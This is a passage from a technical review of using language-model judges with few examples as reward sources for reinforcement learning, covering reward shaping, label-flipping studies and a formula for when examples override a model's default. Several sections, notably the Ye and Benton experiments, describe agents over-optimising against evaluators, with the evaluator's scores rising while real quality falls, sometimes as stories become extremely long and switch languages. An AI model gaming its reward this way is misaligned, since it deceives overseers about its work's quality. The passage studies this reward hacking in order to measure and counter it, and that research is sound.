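Müller and Kudenko use the second condition to explain why a constant tilt is harmful. Adding a reward of $c$ at every step is the same as shaping with a constant potential of $c/(\gamma - 1)$. With $c = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the potential is −5. The potential has to be zero at the end, so proper shaping would give the agent a reward of 0 − (−5) = 5 for finishing. This equals the discounted total of the bonuses it would collect by continuing forever. An ordinary tilt doesn't include this final reward, so the agent loses out by finishing.

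Potential-based shaping doesn't work for the simplest use of few-shot rewards, where the evaluator is the only source of reward, as it was for Kwon and colleagues' agents. Every policy then earns the same return, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the agent learns nothing. The method suits a developer who can detect success in code, such as a won game, and wants the evaluator to help the agent achieve it.

### Shaping with an unreliable judge

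In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) tried this in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They trained a network to estimate whether an agent's actions so far matched an instruction such as "climb down the ladder". The potential was the probability that they matched minus the probability that they didn't, which rescales an option probability. The network's input included how often the agent had used each action, so the researchers extended the proof by treating those frequencies as part of the situation.

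The agents also received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in each of 15 tasks. After 500,000 steps, agents with shaping had completed an average of 1,529 episodes, while agents without it had completed 903. Shaping sped up learning on 11 tasks, made no clear difference on three and slowed it on one. On that last task, the network had misinterpreted the instructions, and it generally had trouble with descriptions containing the word "jump". Wrong shaping rewards can't change which policy is best, but they can still waste much of an agent's training time.

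That judge was a purpose-built network with no examples in a prompt. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) came closer to few-shot rewards in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*. They gave language models a task description and a worked example, then asked whether moving from one situation to the next was good. They used the answers to train a scoring function $\sigma$ with the Bradley–Terry formula, and rewarded the agent with the change in score, $\sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1})$.

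They chose this reward because it shrinks when the model is unsure. If the model ranks situation $a$ above $b$ in a share $c$ of repeated queries, the best fit for that pair on its own is

$$\sigma(a) - \sigma(b) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

When nine out of ten answers favour $a$, the difference is 2.2, and an even split gives zero. An inconsistent model therefore gives the agent no guidance rather than misleading it.

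The researchers tested this in small grid worlds where the agent has to reach a target, sometimes by finding keys to locked doors. GPT-4 ranked at least 98% of the pairs correctly, Mixtral between 60% and 76%, and the smallest model, Llama-3 8B, between 54% and 69%. Rewarding the change in score usually worked better than rewarding the score itself. But with locked doors and one query per pair, neither reward trained a successful agent from Mixtral's or Llama-3 8B's rankings. With those two models, rewarding the score itself worked better for a simulated hopping robot.

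Querying the language model several times about each pair helped the agent. In a simulation where each ranking was only 60% accurate, agents earned nothing with one query per pair but did almost as well as possible with ten. The majority of ten independent rankings of that quality is right about 73% of the time, counting half of the ties as right, and the score model also combines evidence from many pairs. With real rankings from Mixtral, five queries per pair gave the best results in all four tasks tested.

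However, the simulated errors were random, while an evaluator's errors are often systematic. At temperature 0, an evaluator with a fixed prompt gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. The formula treats this agreement as complete confidence and makes the wrong reward as large as possible. Repetition would help more if each query used different examples or put them in a different order.

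Rewarding the change in score didn't prevent all exploitation either. Lin and colleagues still had to subtract a small penalty at each step in most tasks, although its size mattered less than when they used the score directly. Their formula also leaves out the discount factor and doesn't set the final score to zero. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the last situation's score minus the first one's. A constant bias cancels out, but the agent can still gain by ending in a situation that the evaluator overrates. These two choices make the reward usable without a separate goal, but the guarantee no longer holds.

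Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, kept the guarantee. They asked small vision-language models which of two pictures showed a robot arm closer to finishing its task, with no worked examples in the prompt, and trained a scoring function on the answers. They then compared using its score as a potential with using it as a direct reward. In both cases the agent also earned a true reward for each step in which the object was in its goal position.

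| Task | Accuracy of the picture comparisons | Used as a potential | Used as a direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a window | 55% | helped | helped |
| Press a button | 59% | helped | interfered |
| Flip a light switch | 60% | helped | interfered |
| Turn on a burner | 70% | helped | interfered |
| Open a microwave | 75% | helped | helped |

Always choosing the same picture would have been 49.5% accurate, so some of these labels were barely better than chance. The labels' accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the direct reward would do harm. The direct reward helped when the labels were least accurate but did harm when they were 70% accurate, presumably because the mistakes occurred in different situations.

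One of the two models had a strong order bias and preferred the second picture in 81% to 94% of comparisons. This did less harm than it might have because the researchers randomized the order of the pictures. When a pair appears in both orders, it gets contradictory labels that push the two scores closer together, so the bias weakened the signal instead of causing a systematic error.

In another test, in which agents learned to open a door, Müller and Kudenko replaced the language model with a program that gave wrong labels at a chosen rate. Agents learned faster with more accurate labels, and mostly wrong labels slowed them down at first. But even when every label was wrong, the agents eventually learned the task from the true reward. They did better than agents with no shaping, perhaps because chasing any score made them explore more. This is good evidence for the guarantee, but it doesn't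 show that an agent can learn when its only reward comes from a faulty evaluator.

### Training against five graded examples

An agent that receives no true reward may *over-optimise*, meaning that the evaluator's reward keeps rising while the quality of the agent's behaviour falls. Christine Ye and Joe Benton measured this for several kinds of prompt in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. Their agents were language models, and each evaluator was a copy of the model it rewarded.

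In one setting, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment. The evaluator had to imitate the judgement of an expert, played by a stronger model (Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for research plans). The expert critiqued each output and scored it out of 100.

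Training directly on the expert's scores took around 100,000 graded outputs and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton report the improvement from each method that uses fewer expert scores as a share of that gain. For instance, a method that raises the stories' average by 13.65 points recovers 35% of the gain.

The few-shot prompts contained five outputs with the expert's full critiques and scores. To choose between prompts, the researchers measured how well each one made the evaluator agree with the expert. An output's *advantage* is its score minus the average for outputs on the same task, and their training algorithm learns only from advantages. The measure was the correlation between the evaluator's advantages and the expert's, averaged over $n$ tasks:

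$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \operatorname{corr}_y\big(A_{\text{evaluator}}(x,y),\, A_{\text{expert}}(x,y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is a task and $y$ is one of the outputs for it. A constant tilt affects neither this measure nor the training.

Each round of training went as follows:

1. Write 20 candidate prompts for stories, or 10 for plans, and measure $\rho$ for each on 800 to 960 outputs that the expert has graded.
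2. Use the average score from the best three prompts as the reward.
3. Train the agent for 50 steps, then have the expert grade 100 new outputs.
4. If the expert's scores haven't clearly fallen, train for another 50 steps. Otherwise, write new prompts from fresh expert grades.

The researchers compared few-shot prompts with *rubrics*, grading instructions that the expert model wrote based on ten graded outputs. They also tried giving each task its own examples and fine-tuning the evaluator.

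| Evaluator | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's grading instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Five graded examples | largely ineffective | largely ineffective |
| Rubric | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Two graded examples for each task | about 35% | no improvement |
| Fine-tuned on expert critiques and scores | 80% to 100% | 100% |

Some prompts with five examples agreed well with the expert before training, but agents over-optimised against them sooner than against rubrics. This happened whether the examples were part of one long message or appeared as earlier turns of a conversation. A likely explanation, which the researchers didn't test, is that a rubric lists faults to look for in any story, while five critiques mostly concern the faults of five particular stories.

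Examples for each task worked better for Qwen3-8B, perhaps because a critique of another story on the same topic is easier to apply. However, with two examples for each of 500 topics, the run used about 5,000 expert grades, which is no longer a small number but is still far fewer than the 100,000 or so for direct training. Haiku 4.5 gained nothing from such examples, and its rubrics did no better than the plain grading instructions. The prompts may have contained little that it hadn't already learned.

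Ye and Benton tried choosing as examples the outputs on which the evaluator's repeated scores varied most, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert, but neither rule beat random selection. Two prompts written from the same graded outputs differed more than the averages for the different rules did. Candidate prompts made by the same method differed in $\rho$ by around 0.1 in either direction, so it was worth writing several and keeping the best.

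New examples also failed to repair the reward once an agent had exploited it. After the agent had trained on stories for 350 steps, the researchers collected fresh grades and wrote new prompts, but the evaluator's agreement with the expert generally stayed below its original level. With few-shot prompts, it hardly improved. By then the evaluator was giving nearly all the stories high scores, so its scores barely distinguished one story from another.

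High agreement between the evaluator and the expert at the start doesn't guarantee that training will keep raising the expert's score. In theory, a small training step on the evaluator's rewards should raise the expert's score whenever the evaluator's advantages are positively correlated with the expert's. But the correlation describes the outputs that are common now, and training makes rare ones common. Ye and Benton found that predictions based on this theory were usually too optimistic, and often were of an improvement when the expert's scores were falling. Some failures were sudden. In one run with examples for each task, the stories became extremely long and began to switch languages.

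Fine-tuning was much more robust. For stories, an evaluator trained on 20,000 expert critiques with scores, plus 10,000 more in each later round, recovered the whole gap. Starting with 3,000 and adding 1,500 per round recovered about 80%. For plans, these smaller amounts recovered the whole gap. The critiques were essential. An evaluator trained to predict only the scores failed within 200 steps in every round, while one trained only on the critiques did as well as one trained on both.

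These results come from only two tasks, with one or two runs per method and a language model in place of the human expert. The differences between five examples and fine-tuning are large enough to trust despite these limits, but smaller differences, such as 35% against 39% for research plans, are not.

### Why the bargaining agents did better

With only three examples in the evaluator's prompt, Kwon and colleagues' negotiating agents came within about four points of agents trained on the true reward. The two studies' results therefore seem to conflict, but their tasks differ in several ways that all favour the negotiating agents.

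Alice had far fewer ways to exploit the evaluator than an agent that writes stories. She had only five kinds of move, and a simple rule defined each style, whereas a story can go wrong in many more ways and no exact rule defines its quality. The agent in the Ultimatum Game had only two actions, so it had even fewer ways to exploit the evaluator.

Alice also had much less time to find weaknesses in the evaluator. Kwon and colleagues trained her on 250 bargaining situations, once each. Qwen3-8B wrote 64 stories per training step, or nearly 20,000 by step 300, and over-optimisation typically set in within a few hundred steps. Nobody has trained the negotiators for that long, so we don't know whether their good results would last.

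Finally, the negotiation evaluator was a large language model judging a small network that could not write freely, whereas Ye and Benton's evaluators judged agents as capable as themselves. Neither study isolated the effect of any of these differences, but training time is the easiest for a user to control. Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse, so a user should save copies of the agent during training, regularly grade some of its latest episodes by hand, and go back to an earlier copy when the grades fall.

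## Can a few examples override the model's own idea of a good action?

A few examples can change the reward a great deal when the language model has no strong default judgement. In a pilot study by Kwon and colleagues, the only study discussed here that trained agents, swapping the labels on three examples produced an agent that users rated very differently. A strong default is much harder to reverse. In text classification, small and medium-sized models followed reversed labels only part of the time after eight examples, and some large models from 2022 still mostly gave their default labels after 32. Newer models mostly follow a new rule when the prompt states it plainly, but researchers have tested this more with written instructions than with examples.

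### Refining, filling a gap or reversing

How much the examples must change the evaluator's judgement depends on how far its default differs from what the user wants. Suppose an evaluator with no examples in its prompt approves of rejecting insulting offers in the \$10 Ultimatum Game.

If a user's cut-off is slightly different from the evaluator's, both give the same verdict on most offers, so the examples only need to *refine* the default by changing a few close calls. A user who wants Alice to bargain in a "considerate" way may have a private meaning for the word that the evaluator's default doesn't cover. The examples then *fill a gap*. An economist who wants the responder to accept any sum above zero would judge the clearest cases differently from the evaluator, so the examples have to *reverse* its default. If the evaluator then also judges new cases as the economist would, the examples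 have *overridden* the default.

Log-odds show how different these jobs are. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Job | Behaviour | Default probability of "yes" | User's verdict | Change in log-odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | rejects \$2.80 | 0.45 | yes | a rise of more than 0.20 |
| Fill a gap | Alice gives up a hat early | 0.50 | yes | any rise |
| Reverse | rejects \$0.50 | 0.99 | no | a fall of more than 4.60 |

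The examples have to change the evaluator's judgments only where the user disagrees with them. If a user disagreed with every judgment, the developer wouldn't need examples and could just change the parser so that "no" earned 1 and "yes" earned 0. But the economist and the evaluator both approve of accepting \$5, and swapping the rewards would give that choice 0.

### Ten users and an opposite agent

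Kwon and colleagues asked ten people to choose a negotiating style for Alice, either one of the four from the main experiment or one of their own. The participants didn't know how the researchers had defined the four styles. Each read ten negotiations by an agent that had learned only to score points, and picked three as examples. One had to show the chosen style, one had to lack it, and the third could be either. They labeled each example "yes" or "no" for whether Alice had shown the style and added a short explanation.

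The researchers trained one agent with these examples in the evaluator's prompt and a second agent with the same examples but the "yes" and "no" labels swapped. Both agents then took part in ten test negotiations, and the users rated how well each agent matched their chosen style, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The agent trained with the original labels averaged 3.72, and the one trained with swapped labels averaged 1.56. Four users had chosen gentle styles such as polite or considerate, four tougher styles such as stubborn or ambitious, and two a versatile style.

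This is the most direct evidence that labels in a prompt can steer an agent, because the prompts for each pair of agents used the same example negotiations. It is weaker evidence that examples can override the model's own idea of a good action. A language model has little reason to prefer stubbornness to politeness when dividing hats and balls, since its training text contains praise for both. Its default preference is therefore weak, and even three examples may be enough to outweigh it.

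The meaning of the word "stubborn" is harder to override. If the prompts named the style, as they did in the main experiment, the swapped labels contradicted that meaning, and the evaluator had to go against it to reward the opposite behaviour. The low rating fits this explanation, but contradictory labels could also have made the rewards erratic, and an agent trained on erratic rewards might not match the user's style either. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because users didn't also rate an agent trained without any style.

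### Reversed labels in text classification

Flipped-label experiments test for override more strictly. Researchers reverse every label in the prompt, so that positive film reviews carry the label "negative", and ask the model to classify new reviews. They score its answers against the real labels. In a two-class task, a score well below 50% means the model has adopted the reversed rule.

Wei and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving models 16 examples of each class, with either correct or reversed labels. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, the evaluator in Kwon and colleagues' experiments, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. Swapping all its usual answers would have given 9.7%, so the examples took it about 84% of the way to a full reversal. The original GPT-3 models fell to chance but no lower.

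Google's PaLM scored as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM, a version trained further to follow instructions, never fell below chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that this training made the model rely more on the label words' normal meanings. Such training can't be an obstacle in every model, because text-davinci-002 had it too. All these models are now old, and 32 examples is far more than the three or ten in Kwon and colleagues' prompts.

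Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using at most eight examples. The paper reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition and concludes that few-shot prompts can't override the meaning of labels in models of this size. But the rate would be zero whatever the models did. With $y$ for the true label, $\phi(y)$ for the reversed one and $\hat y$ for the model's answer, it is defined as

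$$P\big(\hat y = y \ \text{ and } \ \hat y = \phi(y)\big).$$

The reversal always changes the label, so no answer can equal both $y$ and $\phi(y)$. Even a model that followed the reversed examples perfectly would score zero.

The accuracy figures are more informative. This table shows the percentage of film reviews that five of the models classified correctly, according to the real labels.

| Model | No examples | 1 reversed | 2 reversed | 4 reversed | 8 reversed |
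|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 90.5 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.6 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.1 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |

With eight examples, the base version of Llama gave the reversed answer 62.6% of the time, so the examples partly overrode its own idea of a good action. The instruction-tuned version followed the examples less, and Flan-PaLM likewise followed examples less than PaLM. Four of the five models' answers were still changing quickly between four and eight examples, so more examples might have shifted them further, but Gemma-3-4B's answers hardly changed.

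A partial override is a problem because the resulting reward doesn't reliably reflect either the model's default or the user's preference. If half of the evaluator's verdicts match the user's preference and the other half match its own default, the reward is, on average, no better than a coin flip.

With more than two labels, the examples can also weaken the model's default judgment without replacing it with the rule they show. In one task, Krishna Kumar rotated the labels of four news topics, so that each topic took another's label. After eight examples, the instruction-tuned Llama gave the true topic for 43.9% of articles, the rotated one for 20.8%, and an answer that fit neither rule for 35.3%. An evaluator that chooses between several grades could fail in the same way.

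*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested, including some with about 1.3 billion weights, got better at giving reversed labels when the prompt contained examples of them. This is evidence against a fixed limit that prevents small models from learning reversed labels, but it doesn't mean that the models gave the reversed label most of the time.

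For tasks with unusual label meanings, Krishna Kumar recommends methods beyond ordinary prompting, such as *symbol tuning*. Developers fine-tune a model on examples that have arbitrary symbols as labels, so the model has to learn each symbol's meaning from the prompt. This changes the model's weights, so it suits the developer of an evaluator rather than a user who has only three examples.

All these experiments reverse the meaning of a word, so they don't quite fit the economist's case. The economist uses "desirable" in its usual sense but disagrees with the evaluator about which actions are desirable. Neutral label words would remove a conflict over the meaning of "positive", but the evaluator could still lean strongly toward one judgment of insulting offers.

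### Reward models that hardly used the labels

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied personalised reward models, which read several pairs of responses marked with a user's preferences and then score new responses for that user. The researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" marks in selected pairs without changing the responses. On average, only 14.05% of the models' previously correct predictions changed.

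The models did use the pairs. On one dataset, adding them to the prompt raised training accuracy from 48% to 97% for a model based on Qwen and from 50% to nearly 100% for one based on Llama. The researchers suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before, instead of which responses the user preferred. They tried some simple changes to the prompt, but none helped.

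High accuracy is therefore not enough to show that an evaluator has learned from a user's labels. Swapping the labels and checking whether the rewards change is an easy additional test. The 14% figure may not carry over to few-shot evaluators, because it comes from reward models that were fine-tuned on many users' histories, which gave them the opportunity to learn the shortcuts. A general-purpose model that sees three negotiations in a prompt has had no such training.

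Wang, Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to store the preferences in a small part of the model's weights. For each pair, the method updates a weight matrix $W$ as follows:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top.$$

Here $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the model's internal summaries of the chosen and rejected responses, $v$ is a direction linked to high rewards, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels reverses the sign of the update, so the labels necessarily affect the weights. The method was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier methods. It requires access to the weights but no lengthy retraining.

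### Written rules that contradict the judge

A user can also state the reversal in words. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge whether answers to health questions met written criteria. In 1,000 conversations, they had another model rewrite a criterion to mean its opposite and kept the answer the same. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in 16.8% of cases for answers written by a Gemma model and 32.2% for answers written by a Llama model.

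The details suggest that these figures reflect something other than adherence to a default. The judge decided that 82.4% of the Gemma answers and 64.7% of the Llama answers violated both the original criterion and its opposite. This may sometimes be correct, since an answer that mentions no dose fails both "gives the right dose" and "gives a wrong dose". The judge may also have tended to choose "violated" whatever the criterion was, or been less likely to approve answers under criteria that call for bad medical advice. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

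The judge was also unreliable when the criterion stayed the same. In a second test, the researchers had a different model write one answer to satisfy a criterion and one to violate it, and the judge told them apart in only 37.7% of pairs. This general weakness probably explains much of its failure with reversed criteria.

More capable judges do much better. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, usually one that contradicted what the judge had learned in training. A judge that follows the reference should be as accurate as before. The table shows the results for science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

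| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges' most serious error was to reject candidates that matched the replacement reference. When the replacement agreed with the judge's knowledge, the loss almost disappeared, so the conflict between them must have caused the problem. Lee and colleagues report that adding examples to the prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning and writing more detailed instructions didn't resolve it, but changing the model did. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any comparison, and the reasoning version of Qwen lost far less than the ordinary one.

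Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed a convention instead of a fact by making 1 mean excellent and 5 mean poor. They converted the resulting grades back to the normal scale and compared them with grades given on that scale. They also ran the normal scale twice to see how often each judge agreed with itself. These are the results for grading summaries.

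| Judge | Same grade, normal scale twice | Same grade, normal and reversed scales |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% |

GPT-5.4 mostly used the new meaning of the numbers, while GPT-4o-mini often kept using the old one. But even GPT-5.4's agreement fell from 74.4% to 58.9% with a ten-point scale. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so current evaluators will probably follow a clearly stated unusual rule at least as well.

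Both experiments are about facts and conventions, but a model's preferences may be harder to override. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) gave Qwen3 models of several sizes explicit criteria for choosing between two responses. The models were clearly less accurate when the criteria favoured the less popular response. The paper attributes this to training that taught the models the majority's preferences. A user with unusual tastes may therefore get less accurate rewards than other users, even after stating those tastes precisely.

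GPT-5's acceptance of a false reference answer is poor evidence that three examples would make it reward an action it treats as harmful. Developers deliberately train models to keep some moral and safety judgements whatever the prompt contains, which they don't do for the numbering of a scale.

### Pictures that contradict expectations

Examples work better when they only need to direct the model to evidence it has neglected. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models edited pictures, such as one of a peacock with three legs, and asked how many legs were visible. Models often answered "2", as they would for a normal peacock. The other tasks involved an animal's colour, a traffic sign's shape, the direction an object faces and the position of one object relative to another.

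The researchers balanced the answers among the examples as far as possible and mixed edited pictures with ordinary ones. The table shows how 16 examples changed the accuracy of two models, in percentage points.

| Model | Edited pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion weights | +15.1 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion weights | +27.2 | +2.9 |

The gains were almost entirely on the edited pictures. Examples that taught only the answer format should have helped about equally with both kinds of picture, so these examples must have weakened the models' reliance on what is typical. Versions with 4 and 8 billion weights gained less, and the 8-billion version became 11.5 points worse at telling which way objects faced in unusual pictures.

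In the counting task, the override raised the largest model's accuracy by 29.4 points on edited animals, but even this model became 6.3 points less accurate on ordinary ones. The economist faces the same risk, since examples that make the evaluator less critical of low offers may also make it less reliable at judging fair ones.

These results are encouraging for evaluators that monitor robots, which could otherwise report the usual outcome whenever a task looks familiar. But the right answer was visible in every picture, and the examples showed the model where to look for it. A description of the Ultimatum Game, by contrast, doesn't show that an insulting offer is worth accepting, so that judgement has to come from the economist's labels.

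### How many examples does it take?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula for how a model moves from its default to a rule that the examples demonstrate. Applied to an evaluator, the probability that it follows the user's rule after $N$ examples is

$$p(N) = \sigma\big(b + g\,N^{1-a}\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

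The function $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. The three constants are:

- $b$, the log-odds of the user's rule before any examples, which is strongly negative when the default is firm;
- $g$, the evidence from the first example;
- $a$, a discount between 0 and 1 for repetition.

Earlier research found that language models gain less from each further example, with the $n$-th adding an amount roughly proportional to $n^{-a}$, so the total from $N$ examples grows roughly as $N^{1-a}$. An ideal reasoner that learned equally from every example would have $a = 0$, and its log-odds would rise in a straight line. With $g = 1$ and $a = 0.3$, the second example adds 0.62 to the log-odds and the sixteenth adds 0.31.

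The formula assumes that every example favours the user's rule over the default, so the economist's approval of accepting \$5 doesn't count towards $N$.

The *tipping point* is the number of examples at which the two rules are equally likely. The log-odds are then zero, so $g N^{1-a} = -b$, and

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{g}\right)^{1/(1-a)}.$$

The next table applies the formula to three defaults of different strength, again with the illustrative values $g = 1$ and $a = 0.3$. Each cell gives the probability that the evaluator follows the user's rule.

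| Examples | Weak default (user's rule starts at 30%) | Firm default (2%) | Very firm default (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

A single example overrides the weak default, while the firm one takes about 7 and the very firm one about 16. Without the discount for repetition, the last two would take about 4 and 7. Three examples are more than enough for the weak default but too few for the other two, which would explain why three examples could steer a negotiating style even if they couldn't reverse a firmer judgement.

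With the firm default, three examples raise the probability from 0.02 to 0.15, but the parsed rewards stay the same through the first six examples and then switch suddenly.

### How well does the formula fit?

In one test of the formula, Bigelow and colleagues had a model label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, after giving it examples in which the three labels were rotated. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the probabilities the model gave to the rotated labels. The model needed many more examples to adopt these labels than to change its behaviour in the paper's other tasks. For those tasks, the researchers had chosen behaviours that models could learn within 128 examples.

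The high correlation overstates how well a user could forecast a reward. The researchers fitted the constants to averages over 100 random sets of examples, and they note that the formula fits these averages better than the raw data. A user would have only one set, and its tipping point could be well above or below the average. The fit also covered different strengths of *activation steering*, a technique that adds a chosen direction to the model's internal values. The researchers tested the formula on held-out steering strengths rather than longer prompts, so the result doesn't show that measurements with a few examples can predict the effect of many.

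In the formula, steering adds a constant to the log-odds, as if the model had started with a different default. If steering raised the log-odds of the user's rule by 2, it would take about 2.5 examples instead of 7 to override the firm default in the table. A developer who can change the evaluator's internal values could then do it with three examples. However, very strong steering pushed the models' answers towards chance.

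In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) used a more general version of the formula to study how Llama-3.1-8B learns the structure of a network. The prompts contained long sequences of words, each next to the previous one on either a grid or a ring. The model needed more text to settle on the grid than on the ring, because the grid has more connections and so takes more information to describe. If the same holds for rewards, a user with a complicated rule starts further from the tipping point than one with a simple rule.

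Their version also lets the final accuracy level off below 100%, so a model can pass its tipping point and still not follow the new rule reliably. They found signs in the model's internal values that it both inferred the overall structure and copied word pairs it had just seen. An evaluator like this could learn part of a user's rule and imitate the nearest examples for the rest. However, the evidence comes from one model on an artificial task, with sequences much longer than a few labelled negotiations.

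### Why the reward is least stable near the tipping point

Small changes to the prompt matter most near the tipping point, because a shift in log-odds changes a probability most when the probability is close to 0.5. The table adds a tilt of 1 in either direction to the firm default from above. Reordering the examples can cause a tilt at least this large.

| Examples | Tilt of −1 | No tilt | Tilt of +1 | Rule that the parsed reward follows |
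|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.32 | the default in all three cases |
| 7 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | depends on the tilt |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 | the user's in all three cases |

With seven examples, their order alone could decide which rule the agent learns. A user is likely to stop adding examples at about this point, when the evaluator first gives the right verdict on a test case. The prompt will then seem to work, but a minor edit could reverse the reward.

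Examples may also override a firm default for some behaviours before others. Suppose the probability of the economist's verdict starts at 2% for an offer of \$2 and at 0.1% for an offer of \$0.50, and each probability rises along its own curve as examples are added. After ten examples, the probabilities are 75% and 13%. The agent then learns to accept \$2 but still refuse \$0.50, a policy that neither the economist nor the unprompted evaluator would have chosen.

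If the evaluator's option probabilities are available, a developer can roughly estimate the tipping point before training. Let $s(N)$ be the log-odds of the user's verdict with $N$ examples, averaged over several example sets and over test cases where the user disagrees with the default. Then

$$b = s(0), \qquad g = s(1) - s(0), \qquad 1 - a = \frac{\ln\big[(s(4) - s(0))/g\big]}{\ln 4}.$$

If the three measurements are −3.9, −2.9 and −1.25, then $g$ is 1, $a$ is about 0.3 and the tipping point is about 7. Three constants can always fit three measurements, so the developer should check the forecast with a longer prompt before relying on it. If $s(4)$ is barely above $s(0)$, more examples of the same kind are unlikely to help, and a written rule or a different evaluator would be better.
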